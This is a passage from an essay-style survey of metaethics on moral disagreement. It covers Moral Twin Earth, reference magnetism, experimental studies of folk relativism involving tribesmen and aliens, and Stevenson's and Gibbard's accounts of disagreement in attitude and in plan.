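Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people have the intuition but denies that it is evidence. She first corrects a flaw in the usual presentation. Horgan and Timmons describe the twins as using the terms "good" and "right", but linguists commonly count words by their meanings, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money are two words. On that count, saying that the twins use our word "right" already implies that their word means the same as ours. Dowell therefore gives the twins a word "R", whose use resembles our use of "right", and asks whether English speakers can tell that the two words mean the same.

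She thinks they can't, and that the comparison with Putnam makes this hard to see. When we refuse to call XYZ "water", we are using our own word to classify a liquid. If competence with "water" involves some implicit grasp of what makes a liquid water, the refusal is evidence about our word. But the judgment that "R" means the same as "right" is about how our language relates to one that nobody speaks. Knowing how to use "elm" doesn't tell an English speaker which word in an unknown language translates it, and Dowell sees no reason for "right" to differ.

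She supports this with facts about how children learn. The average child knows about 60,000 words by the end of high school, and picks up many of them after hearing them once. A blind child may recognise water by taste and feel, and have encountered it only in bathtubs and sippy cups. The child can still ask for water and get it, and that is all the competence a theory of meaning has to explain. Children learn moral words early too, and it is implausible that they first need the skills of a linguist deciphering an unknown language.

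Dowell finds a suitable alternative in Ruth Millikan's theory that an expression's meaning depends on what has kept people using it. Her example is beavers, which slap the water with their tails to signal danger. Most slaps are false alarms, but a slap still means danger, because hiding helps the other beavers only when there is danger. If moral words work like this, their reference depends on a history that speakers may know nothing about. Our feeling that the twins disagree with us could then be mistaken, even if it is sincere and widespread.

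One can answer Dowell by restating the intuition as a judgment about English. When we say "The twins think that this killing isn't wrong", we are using our own word "wrong". If competent speakers still find this report natural when they know which properties regulate each word, their judgment is ordinary evidence about how English speakers use "wrong". By contrast, "The twins think that this glass of XYZ is water" is misleading once we know the chemistry, because the twins have made no mistake about the glass.

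This answer restores only some of the evidence. Dowell could say that we make such reports out of habit, because translating foreign moral words as "right" and "wrong" has worked well enough between human languages. We might do better to ask someone who grew up on both planets and speaks both languages fluently, but we can only imagine her and guess at her answer.

### Accepting that nobody disagrees

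Some critics advise naturalists to accept that Earthlings and twins are talking past each other, and to explain why they seem to disagree. One explanation is that readers overlook details of the story. Another is that we don't yet know which property regulates our own moral words, so when we hear a consequentialist argue with a Kantian, we imagine the familiar kind of argument between neighbours. Similarly, people in 1750, who didn't know water's chemical composition, might have thought that they disagreed with the twins about "water".

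Michael Rubin has defended Horgan and Timmons against this strategy. Their paper *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* also answers a debunking argument by Jorn Sonderholm. The comparison with 1750 suggests why the strategy has trouble. Putnam's space travellers change their minds as soon as they learn about XYZ. But Horgan and Timmons tell their readers at the outset which property regulates each word, and many readers still think that the parties disagree. If the intuition came from ignorance of those facts, learning them should have removed it.

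The strategy also leaves a visitor to Moral Twin Earth having to choose whether to consult what is right or what is R before she acts, even if she knows everything about both. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes this point and adds that it would be practically as bad for us to have only the twins' knowledge as to have false beliefs about what is right. Merli proposed locating the conflict at this stage. He suggested that naturalists keep their account of moral judgments but treat the "ought" that immediately precedes action as the expression of an attitude. Earthlings and twins would then clash over what to do, even if their moral claims were all true.

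### Disagreement through what the speakers mean

Geirsson replied in 2005 that people can disagree even when their words refer to different things. He uses a well-known distinction between what an expression refers to and what a speaker uses it to refer to. For example, I say at a party that the man drinking a martini is over six feet tall. I mean Phil, who is holding a martini glass, and you reply that Phil isn't that tall. But Phil's glass contains water, and the only man drinking a martini is standing behind him. My phrase therefore refers to the other man, but you understood that I meant Phil, so we really do disagree about Phil's height.

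Geirsson thinks the same can happen on Putnam's Twin Earth. Thirsty visitors ask for "water", drink the XYZ their hosts bring them, and call it good. They can then argue with their hosts about whether the quality of the "water" is killing salmon in a river, because for the moment both sides are using the word for XYZ. Disagreement may not even require a word to refer to anything, since seventeenth-century scientists seriously disagreed about phlogiston, which doesn't exist.

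These examples refute the general principle that people must mean the same by their words to disagree, but it is less clear that they help with Moral Twin Earth. The two guests at the party disagree about Phil, and they share the expression "over six feet tall". The Earthling and the twin also share a subject, the killing, but they seem to disagree about whether it is right. If the Earthling uses "right" for one property and the twin uses it for another, knowing that both mean the same killing doesn't help. One of them could adopt the other's use, as the thirsty visitors do, but the twin can then agree that the killing produces the most happiness.

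In 2014, Geirsson added that reference is only part of a word's meaning. On Putnam's account, the meaning of "water" also includes its grammatical category, the fact that it names a natural kind and a liquid, and a stereotype of something colourless and tasteless. Moral words on the two planets could share such a component, and Geirsson argues that this is enough for substantive disagreement. But "water" on Earth and "water" on Twin Earth share a stereotype too, and speakers on the two planets don't disagree about what is water. The shared component of moral words must therefore include something that "water" lacks, presumably the words' importance in deciding what to do.

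### The defence in *Moral Kombat*

In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow say more about what that component could be. They defend analytic naturalism, on which a moral word gets its meaning from its role in a community's folk moral theory, roughly the system of principles behind its moral thinking. The role includes links between obligation, blame, motives and reasons, as well as views about which acts are obligatory. The word refers to whichever property best fits the whole role. Horgan and Timmons object that, on this view, two communities with different folk theories would mean different things by their moral words and so could not disagree.

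Elliott and Isserow imagine two speakers, Sonya from Earth and Kano from Outworld. Sonya says "Giving to charity is obligatory", and Kano says "Giving to charity is not obligatory". To make the case as hard as possible for their own view, Elliott and Isserow assume that the two speakers use "obligatory" to refer to different properties and that both are right. They still think that Sonya and Kano probably disagree.

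One of their examples shows how this could be. Kano has told Sonya that a match will start when it next rains. He sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Their remarks could both be true, but given what each knows about the other's beliefs, she has clearly expressed disagreement with him. By contrast, if Kano seems to approve of torturing puppies, and "torture" turns out to be the Outworld word for playing with them, no disagreement remains.

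The same thing happens with charity. Sonya thinks obligations supply especially weighty reasons that don't depend on self-interest, so she believes there are usually such reasons to give. Kano's theory connects his word to reasons in the same way, so he believes there aren't. The claim about reasons contains neither "obligatory" nor its Outworld counterpart, and their beliefs about it can't both be true. So at most one of the two moral theories can be entirely correct, even if what each speaker said was true.

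This also helps with the part of the chauvinism charge that concerns understanding. Horgan and Timmons argue that if moral concepts belonged to a folk theory, outsiders could not grasp them. Elliott and Isserow reply that Sonya can understand Kano's word by learning how his theory relates obligation, blame and reasons to each other and to everything else. She can do this without believing the theory, just as she can consider changes to her own theory without accepting them.

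Their answer depends on Sonya and Kano meaning the same thing by "reason". Eklund's imagined community shows how they could fail to, because even its "ought" applies to different things from ours. Elliott and Isserow reply that the same argument can be repeated for "reason". If two complete theories of reasons are connected to the non-normative world in similar ways but apply to different acts, they will probably imply inconsistent claims about that world.

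That is less convincing than the case of charity, because it is hard to say what the inconsistent claims would be. If they concern what moves people or makes them feel guilty, Sonya could be right about people on Earth and Kano about people on Outworld. The theories conflict only if both make claims about all agents, and an account that indexes every claim to a community allows no such claims.

### One property for both words

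Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, try to show that the twins' word refers to the same property as ours. They draw on an idea of David Lewis's, now known as reference magnetism. The way people have used a word rarely settles what it refers to. Everything we have called green so far is also "green until 2100 and blue afterwards", but "green" doesn't refer to that property. Lewis thought that some properties mark real divisions in the world, and that a word tends to refer to one of these even if another property fits its past use equally well or slightly better.

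If there is a single privileged moral property, both "right" and its twin could refer to it. The Earthling and the twin would then contradict each other, and at least one would be mistaken about what is right. Causal regulation would be only part of what determines reference, so step 3 would no longer follow from the difference in regulation.

An obvious worry is that it is unclear what makes a property privileged. If it is closeness to fundamental physics, then neither producing the most happiness nor passing a test about universal laws is especially privileged. Van Roojen suggests that privilege depends on the kind of inquiry in which people use the word, so ethics can have its own real divisions, as biology does. But Horgan and Timmons could ask why the twins' inquiry should have the same divisions as ours. A naturalist who answers that both communities are doing ethics is relying on the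 similarity in their practices, which is also what makes the twins seem to disagree with us.

Reference depends on use as well as privilege. Even when a property is highly privileged, a community's word will refer to something else if the community's use is different enough.

### From twins to Babyeaters and maximisers

The twins are almost human. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the twins use their moral words both to guide choice and to reason about well-being. These words therefore share both the practical role and the subject matter of ours, and we can't tell from the story which of the two produces the intuition that we and the twins disagree. Hare would say the role does, but Foot could say that the twins pass her test because they connect what they call right with human good and harm.

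Elliott and Isserow describe a case in which the intuition fades. Suppose that Outworlders call an act "right" only if it involves strenuous exercise, call it "permissible" when it involves going to the gym, and recommend "obligatory" acts as a way to lose fat and gain muscle. We would then be inclined to say that they are talking about exercise. Väyrynen likewise suspects that the intuition would weaken if the twins' property were completely unfamiliar and matched no serious theory of goodness on Earth. A consequentialist can recognise the twins' view as one that some of her colleagues defend, but nobody on Earth defends the view that a heap of 7 is better than a heap of 8. So we can't simply apply the verdict on the twins to the Pebblesorters, even though their word guides their lives as our word guides ours.

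The Babyeaters are much closer to the twins. No serious human theory recommends eating children, but the Babyeaters defend it with reasons of a familiar kind, and they use their word to blame and justify as we do. *Moral Kombat* suggests that the disagreement could be about reasons. A Babyeater believes parents have weightier reasons to eat their children than to spare them, whatever they themselves would prefer, and the human crew believe they don't. Anyone who thinks we disagree with the twins about killing one to save many should therefore find it hard to accept Yudkowsky's claim that we don't disagree with the Babyeaters. The main doubt is whether the Babyeaters would ever converge with us. If they wouldn't, Väyrynen's dilemma applies to them with more force than to the twins, because their beliefs differ more from ours to begin with.

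The paperclip maximiser has very little of what the intuition depends on. It resembles another of Elliott and Isserow's inventions, a society of purely economic agents who weigh their reasons to decide what they ought to do all things considered, but never think about morality. Suppose the maximiser announces that the Earth "ought" to become paperclips. If this means that everyone's reasons, taken together, favour the plan, the human crew can deny it, and the two sides disagree as Sonya and Kano do. But the maximiser has no use for such a claim. It chooses whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips, and the crew may agree with it about which action that is. Its "ought" then works like the word for XYZ. Once we know what it refers to, we can accept what the maximiser says and still try to stop it.

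## What people say when a human and an alien disagree

Philosophers have mostly tested claims about the human and the alien against their own sense of what sounds natural to say. Since 2011, researchers have also put such cases to students and paid online participants. The alien in these experiments is more like the paperclip maximiser than the Babyeaters or the people of Moral Twin Earth, which limits what we can learn from the answers about the other two.

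### A stabbing, a killing and the Pentars

Earlier studies suggested that most people think only one side of a moral dispute can be right. When Shaun Nichols asked about two men who disagree over whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, about 78 per cent said that one man was right and the other wrong. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) suspected that such answers depend on who is disagreeing. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether January is a winter month can both be right if they live in different hemispheres, but not if they live in the same one.

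Their first study gave two short cases to 223 students at Baruch College in New York. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds him extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests the sharpness of an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. The students imagined that a classmate thinks the act morally wrong and that someone else thinks it permissible. Depending on the group, this other person was one of the following:

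- Sam, an ordinary student at their own college
- a member of the Mamilons, an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture
- a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe

The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

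American students might simply think it rude to call another culture's morals mistaken, so the researchers repeated the study with 151 students in Singapore. The ratings followed a similar pattern, but the effect was much weaker. The other judge's identity accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 16 per cent in New York.

In a third study, 61 students judged all three cases side by side and still treated them differently, with averages of 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7. People often stop treating cases differently when they can compare them and regard the difference as a bias.

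In the fourth study, the killer and the stabber were American for half of the 118 students and Algerian for the other half. Their nationality made no overall difference, but the identity of the judge still did. The effect of the judge's identity counts against the rule that "wrong" takes its standard from the agent, because under that rule the judge's background is irrelevant. Changing the agent's nationality is a weaker test of the rule, since both countries' standards presumably forbid killing a child for being ugly.

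Two more studies tested whether the students were relativists about everything, or just meant that both sides were reasonable. The average rating was 3.3 when a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, or about breaking a promise to take a sick child to hospital. It was 5.5 when they disagreed about whether pasta grows on trees or whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. In the last study, students tended to deny that one of the moral beliefs must be incorrect (2.9), but leaned towards saying that one of the two people must lack a good reason for their belief (4.4). The pattern was reversed for pasta and Napoleon, with averages of 4.7 for an incorrect belief and 3.0 for lacking a good reason. Both studies used only the Mamilon, so they don't show how people would have answered about the Pentar.

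The main effect has held up. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication by Cova and colleagues (2018), who found a difference between conditions in the same direction. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, repeated part of the fourth study with 615 Americans online and found averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. The averages again declined, but even the one for the alien was slightly above the midpoint of 4. So it's well established that people become less sure that someone must be wrong as the judges become more different, but the evidence is weaker that they tend to think nobody must be wrong.

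### Separating disagreement from error

Many philosophers have reasoned that if two people disagree about whether an act is wrong, at least one of them must be saying something false. Khoo and Knobe (2018), in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested whether ordinary speakers make the same inference. In their story, Jim overhears someone say that Dylan didn't do anything morally wrong, and interrupts, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Depending on the version, the person Jim contradicts is a classmate, a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial.

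Some participants rated whether at least one judgment must be incorrect, and others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No". In a second experiment, Khoo and Knobe removed "No" from Jim's reply and asked directly whether the two speakers disagree. The table gives the average ratings from these experiments and from the studies that asked only about error.

| Study | Participants | Question | Same culture | Tribe | Alien |
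|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, first study | 223 | Must one be wrong? | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, cases side by side | 61 | Must one be wrong? | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sousa and colleagues, replication | 615 | Must one be mistaken? | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Khoo and Knobe, first experiment | 248 in total | Must one be incorrect? | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| | | Was it appropriate to say "No"? | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
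| Khoo and Knobe, second experiment | 521 in total | Must one be incorrect? | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| | | Do they disagree? | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

As the judges become more different, people remain confident that the judges disagree but become less confident that one of them is wrong. A third experiment, with 299 participants, found that this gap is much smaller when a human and an alien disagree about a historical fact. When a Pentar claimed that Napoleon used to go into battle on a helicopter, people thought that Jim could say "No" (average 5.6) and that one of the two must be incorrect (5.2). For the stabbing, the averages were 5.1 and 3.7.

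Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so the averages don't reveal how many individuals think that Jim and the Pentar disagree and also that neither need be wrong. But the gap is too large to put down to chance. It supports Dreier's starting point that parties with different moral systems can disagree, while casting doubt on his use of this against speaker relativism. (Khoo and Knobe's own explanation, that the speakers make conflicting proposals about what their conversation should take for granted, is one of several theories of disagreement without contradiction.)

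The results also bear on Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment in which Horgan and Timmons infer from the apparent disagreement between speakers on two planets that their moral words can't refer to different properties. Suarez (2021), in *Theory-Indexed Moral Contextualism*, uses the experiments to argue that Horgan and Timmons overlooked cases in which both parties speak truly. Suarez imagines twins who aren't human-like and call an act good if it accumulates enough nitrogen. If we say that killing for nitrogen is wrong and they deny it, Suarez thinks both claims could clearly be true.

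That is plausible, but it concerns a different case. Horgan and Timmons's twins care about well-being and argue as we do, so readers may be willing to say that a nitrogen-collector is talking about something else without saying so of the twins. The Pentars also help little here, because they resemble the nitrogen-collectors. The Mamilon is the closest thing to a twin in the experiments, and the ratings for him never fell clearly below the midpoint when the act was a killing or a stabbing.

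### When children start to make an exception for aliens

Young children almost always say that only one side can be right. Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues told children about Sarah, who believes it's okay to hit and kick other children, and Sophie, who believes it isn't. All of the 5- and 7-year-olds and 94 per cent of the 9-year-olds said that only one of the girls could be right. Beebe warns against calling these children objectivists. Sarah and Sophie presumably belong to the same culture, so a cultural relativist would also say that only one of them is right.

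In *Children's developing metaethical judgments* (Schmidt, Gonzalez-Cabrera and Tomasello, 2017), 136 children aged 4, 6 and 9 watched two parties disagree about whether an act was wrong. One party, from the child's own group, condemned the act. The other thought it was okay, and was either from the same group or an extraterrestrial with different preferences and a different background. The 9-year-olds were more likely to say that both could be right when the second party was the extraterrestrial, but the younger children were not. Whether the second party was an extraterrestrial made no such difference when the disagreement was about whether there could be different physical laws.

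A study by Larisa Heiphetz and Liane Young suggests that the younger children understood that "both are right" was a possible answer. In that study, 4- to 6-year-olds were more likely to say that only one person could be right about hitting than about telling a small lie to make someone feel better (Dolan, 2016, *Even young children can distinguish between different kinds of moral beliefs*). So children of that age already treat some moral questions as having more than one right answer, but the idea that the answer could depend on who is judging seems to come later.

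### Did the alien understand the stabbing?

Sousa and colleagues explain the adults' answers differently. Someone who hears that a Mamilon sees nothing wrong with a stabbing may suppose that the Mamilon is imagining a different stabbing, perhaps a ritual the victim agreed to. The Mamilon's judgment might then be correct about that act. But this would be a misunderstanding about the facts and wouldn't make morality relative.

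After their replication, the researchers asked participants what they had assumed. People tended to agree that the American judge understood that the victim didn't want anyone to harm him (5.7 out of 7). They agreed less about the tribesman (4.5) and tended to disagree about the alien (3.4). Participants who thought the second judge understood this were also more likely to say that someone must be mistaken. But this explains only part of the effect. Average agreement that someone must be mistaken was originally 1.5 points lower for the alien than for the fellow student, and it was still about 1.1 points lower after the researchers accounted for two assumptions about what the judge understood.

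They then rewrote the cases to leave less room for misunderstanding. The child was now healthy, the victim of the stabbing was innocent and unwilling, and the second judge thought the act "NOT wrong, even if Americans think it is wrong". This time 244 participants chose one of three answers rather than a point on a scale: only the American's thought is correct, both are correct, or there is no truth of the matter. When the second judge was another American, 82 per cent chose the first answer, compared with 74 per cent for the tribesman and 53 per cent for the alien.

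This alien didn't experience friendship, love, pleasure or pain, and some participants seem to have thought that it couldn't know what a stabbing is like. So in the next study, 238 people read about an alien that varied in what it felt and what it understood:

| The alien | Only the American is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels as humans do and understands that being stabbed hurts them | 74% | 6% | 19% |
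| Lacks these feelings but understands | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Lacks these feelings and doesn't understand | 48% | 34% | 18% |

Whether people say that only the American is correct therefore depends much more on what the alien understands than on what it feels. The Babyeaters know that their children suffer, so we might expect most people to say that only the human crew are correct.

However, Sousa and colleagues also left the pentagons out of their descriptions of the alien in these two studies, so the alien no longer had a rival standard. According to speaker relativists, an alien's claim is true only if its own standard permits the act, and readers have little reason to think that an alien with human feelings has a standard that permits random stabbings. The answers about this alien are therefore no evidence against speaker relativism. The tribesman is a better test because his people value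 war and honour above all else, and a large majority of readers still said that only the American was correct.

Their last two experiments come closest to the Babyeaters. Participants read about the Mamilons, who commonly kill healthy children whom the parents find unattractive and see nothing wrong with it. A Mamilon named Baako has done this, and an outsider says that it is still wrong. In the first experiment, 88 per cent of those who read this version said the outsider was correct. In the second, the outsider claimed that the killing was wrong "independent of any prevailing cultural norms", and 92 per cent agreed. When the child was instead dying of a painful and contagious disease, agreement fell to 58 per cent in the first experiment and 37 per cent in the second. Sousa and colleagues conclude that people regard harmful acts as objectively wrong when they see them as unjust.

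They add that no relativist or subjectivist could have agreed with the second outsider. That is true of someone who thinks wrongness depends on the norms of the agent's culture, but not of Dreier's speaker relativist. Alastair, his utilitarian, would call Baako's act wrong whatever the Mamilons' norms permit, because his own moral system does not depend on those norms. So the experiments are strong evidence against "it's right for them", but they leave open whether the speaker's moral system sets the standard for "wrong".

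### What "both could be correct" might mean

Beebe, like Pölzler, once thought that we could learn almost nothing from questions like these about whether people are objectivists. He now thinks that most such questions measure whether people believe that the truth of one claim rules out the truth of the other. But people could have several reasons for denying that one judge must be wrong, and most of those reasons have little to do with relativism.

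Participants may think the Pentar's word means something else. Yudkowsky's followers could say that "wrong" does not shift with the speaker, and that participants charitably interpret the Pentar as talking about what is good for pentagons. Both speakers would then be right, just as they would be if "wrong" did shift. The ratings for "No" count somewhat against this, since it would be odd to interrupt a Pentar who was only discussing pentagons. But some participants may have thought it appropriate to speak up because the Pentar seemed to be condoning a stabbing. Researchers could test this better by telling participants that the Pentar learned English from humans and uses "wrong" to blame and criticise as humans do.

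They may also be excusing the alien. One of Sousa and colleagues' participants wrote that a being that can't feel pleasure or pain couldn't tell right from wrong. That is a reason not to blame the alien, or perhaps not to count it as a judge at all, but it's no reason to think its claim is true. The evidence on the Mamilon counts against this explanation, because students who were asked about his reasons leaned towards saying that someone had bad reasons. The Pentar's psychology gives people much more reason to excuse it, and the researchers didn't ask about its reasons.

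Other participants seem to have described only what the judges think. One wrote that the alien's outlook "makes her view correct in the eyes of her people". Objectivists could agree with that, just as they could agree that the Earth was flat in the eyes of people who believed it was.

Some people may give relativist answers because they want to appear tolerant. Sarkissian and colleagues cite studies in which people who gave such answers were also more tolerant of those who disagreed with them. Beebe describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, who told some participants to expect a competitive argument and others to expect to learn from the other person. Those who expected to learn were less inclined to say that one side must be wrong. The Singapore sample doesn't rule this explanation out, since students there may also want to seem tolerant. But a general wish to be polite can't fully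 explain the relativist answers, because people readily said that a Mamilon or a Pentar must be wrong about Napoleon.

Finally, people may have no settled view. The New York students' ratings about the Pentar had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.28, which is more than if they had chosen each number from 1 to 7 equally often. Many of them must have given ratings near the ends of the scale, whereas the ratings would have clustered around 4 if most students had been undecided. They could still have made up their minds on the spot, and Beebe's own studies suggest that answers are easy to influence. People were less inclined to say that one side must be mistaken if they had just considered how much their society disagrees about the issue.

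### From answers to meanings

Beebe argues that his own view, on which the conversation supplies the standard, explains the whole pattern best. If the standard for "wrong" were fixed, someone would have to be mistaken in every dispute, whereas if "wrong" reported each speaker's own attitudes, nobody would have to be. He thinks the assessor rule also fails, because the participants are the assessors and all belong to cultures that clearly forbid stabbing strangers. Under that rule, they should say that one judge is wrong even when the other is a Mamilon.

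Beebe's view has trouble explaining why people say that Jim and the Pentar are both correct. The two are in one conversation but share very little about stabbing, so by his account their claims may be neither true nor false. People who see this should instead say that there is no truth of the matter. The original scale can't distinguish these two answers. When Sousa and colleagues offered them as separate options for the alien that feels nothing, 28 per cent said that both were correct and 19 per cent that there was no truth of the matter. But those participants weren't told that the judges were talking to each other, so Beebe can reply that the standard for each claim came from its own setting.

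All such arguments need a way to infer what people's words mean from their answers. Khoo and Knobe explain how this could work with the word "here". Suppose one person says "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second" and someone elsewhere says "The speed of light here is not 186,000 miles per second". People who know no physics might say that both could be right. They would be mistaken about light, but their answer would still show that they understand how "here" works. So participants' answers can be evidence about moral language even if the participants are wrong about morality.

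The same example shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. People who know that light travels at the same speed everywhere would say that one speaker must be mistaken, even though "here" shifts for them too. People's answers depend on what they believe about the subject as well as on the word, and many people have beliefs about morality itself. A student who has learned in an anthropology course that morality is relative to culture may therefore say that both judges are correct, even if her word "wrong" is fixed. Someone whose religion teaches that God's law binds every creature may say that one judge must be mistaken, even if "wrong" shifts.

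The experiments do cast doubt on a common argument for the fixed view, which is that any competent speaker can see that one party to a moral dispute must be mistaken. Many competent speakers deny this when one party is an alien. Defenders of the fixed view can still hold that these speakers are confused about what their own moral words mean, but they then need other evidence for what those words mean.

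These results don't show whose standard has authority, and Khoo and Knobe say that they are not direct evidence about normative or metaphysical questions. The participants also seem to separate the question of whether the stabbing was wrong from the question of whether only the American was correct. Of those who read about the alien that didn't understand pain, 96 per cent said that they personally thought the stabbing was wrong, but only 48 per cent said that the American alone was correct. So at least 48 per cent condemned the stabbing without saying that the American alone was correct.

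## Conflict without contradictory claims

In 2008 a commenter asked Yudkowsky to suppose that humans and Pebblesorters are at war for control of the galaxy. The commenter asked why someone couldn't end the war by pointing out to both sides that the humans are acting as they ought and the Pebblesorters as they p-ought. Both sides could accept this statement, but it wouldn't settle the conflict, because they want different futures for the same universe. Most people would say that the two species disagree about what is right. If Yudkowsky's account rules that out, it seems to imply that the two sides agree completely even while they are at war.

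Yudkowsky can answer that people who agree about every claim may still have something to fight over. That is true, but it leaves open what the fight consists of. If they are only competing for territory, the commenter hasn't found a moral disagreement.

### Wanting different things

Two people who want different desserts don't disagree, and they aren't in conflict either, since each can order what she likes. Differences in moral practice need not cause conflict either. Suarez, summarising David Copp's reply to Moral Twin Earth, notes that people on Earth would advise their children to lie when someone's life is at risk, while people on Twin Earth would advise theirs not to. As long as the people on each planet raise their own children, both groups can do as they intend.

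A conflict requires aims that can't all be carried out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, philosophers who take moral convictions to be desires can treat a moral disagreement as a case in which people's desires can't all be satisfied. But this isn't enough for disagreement, since the fox and the rabbit meet the condition, and so do two shoppers who reach for the last coat in a sale. The shoppers are rivals, but neither thinks the other is making a mistake, so it would be odd to say that they disagree. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, raise the general puzzle of why we think people so often disagree about morals if moral judgments are more like desires than beliefs.

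### Disagreement in attitude

The philosopher Charles Stevenson was a leading defender of emotivism, the theory that people use moral words to express and influence attitudes such as approval, and not only to describe things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he held that people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't all be true, and in attitude when their attitudes can't all be satisfied. He also required that at least one of them want or need to bring the beliefs or attitudes into line. For example, a union and a company disagree in attitude when the union wants higher wages, the company opposes them, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is.

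This condition excludes the fox, which wants the rabbit but has no interest in changing the rabbit's mind. It works less well for the shoppers. Each would be glad if the other lost interest in the coat, and one might try to put the other off by saying it looks cheap. They would then satisfy Stevenson's definition, although they still seem to be competing rather than disagreeing.

The human crew and the Babyeaters easily fit the definition. The crew want the children to live, the Babyeaters want to eat them, and each side tries to persuade the other. They also disagree little in belief. In one of Stevenson's examples, a mother doesn't want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway. The Babyeaters similarly agree that their children suffer.

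On Stevenson's view, the disagreement would end if both sides' attitudes could be satisfied at once, or if both sides stopped caring whether they could. A treaty might end the disagreement with the Pebblesorters by letting each species arrange its own half of the galaxy as it liked. But no border would satisfy a human who wants the Babyeaters' children to live, because the Babyeaters would still eat them on their own side.

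Stevenson gave reasons a large part in moral argument. He defined a reason as any statement of fact that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. Suppose Smith favours unemployment payments but disapproves of anything that weakens people's independence. Jones can try to change her mind by arguing that the payments would weaken it. This method works by changing beliefs, so it is of little use to the human crew, who can tell the Babyeaters hardly anything new about the children.

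The crew could use what Stevenson called persuasion, which works through the emotional force of words. One form is the persuasive definition, which gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its power to praise or condemn. In Stevenson's example, someone defends an uneducated friend by saying that "culture", in the true sense, means imaginative sensitivity. A human might likewise tell the Babyeaters that true sacrifice means giving up one's own honour so that a child can live. The Babyeaters already admire sacrifice, so this could move them even if it taught them no new fact.

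### Disagreement in plan

Allan Gibbard, a later philosopher in Stevenson's tradition, compared moral and other normative judgments to plans. According to his book *Thinking How to Live* (2003), thinking that someone ought to do something is, roughly, planning to do it if one were in exactly that person's position. People can make such plans even though nobody expects to be in that position. Two people disagree in plan when nobody in that position could follow both of their plans.

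This explains why the diners and the shoppers don't disagree. I want cake and you want fruit, but my plan for what to do in your place, with your tastes, is to order the fruit. Each shopper's plan for what to do in the other's place is to grab the coat.

The human and the Babyeater do disagree in plan. Both can plan for the case of being a particular Babyeater parent standing at the pen, with that parent's upbringing, feelings and knowledge. The human plans to spare the children, and the Babyeater plans to eat them. Because these are different answers to the same question about what to do, the two would disagree even if their species never met. A human victory would not end the disagreement, which ends only when one side changes its plan.

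Reasons can matter here even when they give the listener no new information. The human can point to the child's fear and the parent's love, and ask whether honour outweighs them. The Babyeater already knows about both, but may not have weighed them properly. It may also weigh them again and reach the same answer.

Some humans might fight the Babyeaters without disagreeing with them in this sense. Suppose a crew member thinks that anyone with a Babyeater's whole outlook should eat the children, but she can't bear it and joins the rescue. She and the Babyeaters are then rivals, like the two shoppers. The crew member who slaps his colleague for refusing to impose human standards presumably has a different plan for what to do if he were a Babyeater.

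By this test, the paperclip maximiser appears to disagree in plan with nearly everybody, even though it has no use for blame or justification. Its rule is to do whatever leads to the most paperclips, which implies an answer for every position anyone could occupy, including a human parent's. It may not really have plans for all these positions, since it would consider an imaginary situation only if doing so produced paperclips. But if having the rule is enough to count as having the plans, then parties can disagree in plan with much less in common than the people of Earth and Moral Twin Earth have.

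### A special use for relativists

Relativists can borrow some of this while still holding that moral claims are true only relative to a standard. In *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), his published debate with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, Harman proposed that relativists keep a special use of moral words to express attitudes opposed to those of people with other moralities. The human could then tell the Babyeaters "What you are doing is wrong" without implying that they have any motive to stop. She could not say this under Harman's earlier rule for inner judgments.

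In one of his models of moral language, Stevenson treated "This is good" as roughly equivalent to "I approve of this; do so as well." The first half only reports the speaker's approval. If Smith calls a practice good and Jones calls it bad, their reports are compatible, as they would be under speaker relativism. The conflict comes entirely from the second half, the command. Stevenson thought the model had several faults, including that the command is too blunt, because moral claims usually lead people rather than give them orders.

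Harman's proposal adds a new way to voice a conflict but no new kind of conflict. In the Babyeater case, the opposed attitudes are the ones Stevenson described, and the same things would end the dispute or help to resolve it. The proposal also raises a difficulty for relativism. If people use moral words in the special way whenever they argue with someone whose values differ from theirs, that use begins to look like the ordinary one. Relativists would then need to show that people mean the words in the relative way the rest of the time.

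### Arguing about a word by using it

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain disagreement without requiring moral words to express attitudes. They reject the inference that speakers who disagree must mean the same thing by their words. Hare made this inference about the missionary and the cannibals, and Horgan and Timmons about the twins.

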